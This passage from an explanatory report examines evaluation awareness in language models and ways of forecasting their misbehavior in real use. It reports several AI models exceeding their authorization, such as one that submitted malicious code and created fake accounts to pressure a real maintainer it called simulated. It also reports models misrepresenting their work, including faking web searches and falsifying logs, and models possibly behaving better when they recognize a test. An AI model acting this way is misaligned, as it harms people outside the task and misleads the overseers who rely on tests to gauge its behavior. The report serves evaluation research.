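The judging copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its success shows that tests can be recognized from their transcripts, but not that the model made the same judgment while working on the task. It also implies that the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is at least 0.93, so the rate of harm could differ between them by almost any amount.

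A model's internal activations can also help distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier gave a random test prompt a higher score than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time.

How often a model writes that it is being tested is therefore only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. This also makes trends in such statements hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found statements about being tested in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The later model may recognize fewer tests, or it may only mention them less often. METR (2026), another outside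 evaluator, wrote after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to vary the recognition and keep the task the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activations so that it less often mentioned being tested. In some test scenarios, the model then misbehaved more. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI cites a similar causal effect in its o3 model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

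### Replays of a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied a case of the opposite confusion, in which a model took a real person for part of a test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against real people. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

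*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. Another language model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet. The team added 0 to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work. These stated or implied that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. The team ran each of nine versions 25 times, for 225 runs per model.

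With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%). When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (4% to 30%). Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. This began at about four clarifications, so a tester who relied on its answers from then on would have badly misjudged its actions.

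Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where their own answers predicted real harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

The team then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

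| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Sampling error can't explain the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Even if repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result, 100 scenarios would be plenty to establish the difference. But Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and when the team asked about the test's purpose, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to do both. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

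Under the second explanation, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize about 99.5% of the runs as tests to reach an attack rate of 0.3%, assuming it still attacked in 60% of the runs it didn't recognize and in none of those it did. That is a high recognition rate, but the judging copy of GPT-5.2 did about as well on finished transcripts. A lower rate would be enough if Mythos 5.1 mainly recognized the scenarios most likely to lead to an attack.

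GPT-5.5's rate of zero could rise where attacking is easier, whether or not the model recognizes tests, because its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers when it stopped short of an attack. Most Opus 4.8 runs ended early because the model ran out of room for text, which may have lowered its rate.

A model may behave better than it would in use if it thinks it is in an alignment test, or worse if it thinks its targets are simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate for real systems.

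Discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation would be a mistake, though, because a model may also do so in a real setting. Anthropic reported separate incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal work. They recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

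### Evidence that recognition changes little

Several studies have found that awareness of being tested has small effects on a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tested a formatting tag common in alignment tests and found only a small effect on unauthorized behavior, in the most capable quarter of its models.

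*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at how openly models' reasoning commits to a hinted preference, comparing hints in a user's message with hints in a tool's output. In 11 of 15 models, under 5% of the reasoning in every condition treated the task as an evaluation. Excluding any reasoning that did so never shrank the difference between the two types of hint by more than 0.002.

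Low rates like these limit how much the result can be distorted. If a share r of runs contains such statements, those runs can change the overall rate by at most r, or five points when r is 5%. That may not matter for a common behavior, but five points is far larger than the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. The limit also doesn't cover runs in which the model recognizes the test without saying so in the text.

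In OpenAI's study of o3, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of training. In one of those tests, where the model reports its own survey answers to a safety board, misbehavior stayed high and showed no significant net change. Recognition clearly didn't make the model behave well there, but training changed much else at the same time, so recognition may still have had an effect.

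In another OpenAI test, on falsifying logs, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late training and release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model improved or stopped putting that reasoning into words.

These findings needn't conflict. Nayan and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A tester therefore can't infer the size of b from how often a model recognizes a test or says it is being tested, and has to measure the gap itself for each behavior.

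### Replaying real use

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to shrink the gap by taking the test inputs from real use:

1. Sample conversations that users had with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Have an automatic grader label the responses, and use the rate of each misbehavior as a forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

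For a similar reason, Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary user prompts for their API audits. In the replays, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, four GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others and many rates barely change between models. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

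Replays did better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 13 such cases, they predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replay was right in all five cases where the methods disagreed. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five 1 time in 16. The evidence is promising but limited, particularly since three of the five cases concern the same behavior, extremist content.

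The largest miss for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, so b was 33.5. At the forecast rate, the sampling error is 1.3 per 100,000 with 100,000 replays and 0.4 with a million, but the total error is about 33.5 in both cases.

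Recognition probably wasn't the main cause. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, most of the largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked couldn't explain them. They suspect the replays used different software from the live service to generate responses. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The gap b includes every difference between testing and use, so a large b doesn't by itself show that a model recognized the test.

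Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files and outside systems. Williams and colleagues used one language model to simulate the tools and another to judge which transcript in each pair was real and which was simulated. At first, the judge picked the simulated transcript as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. Guessing would give 50%, but a better judge might still find a difference.

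OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Outside testers don't have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Both sources contain only situations that users of earlier models created, so they can miss failures that depend on new abilities. They can also miss failures too rare to appear in the sample.

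After release, a developer can estimate b by subtracting the test rate from the rate in use, but this takes many conversations when both rates are low. Distinguishing 10 cases per 100,000 from 20 with 80% power takes about 235,000 conversations from testing and as many from use. The developer could then use the estimate to correct the forecast for the next model, provided that b stays the same. It may not, since Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.
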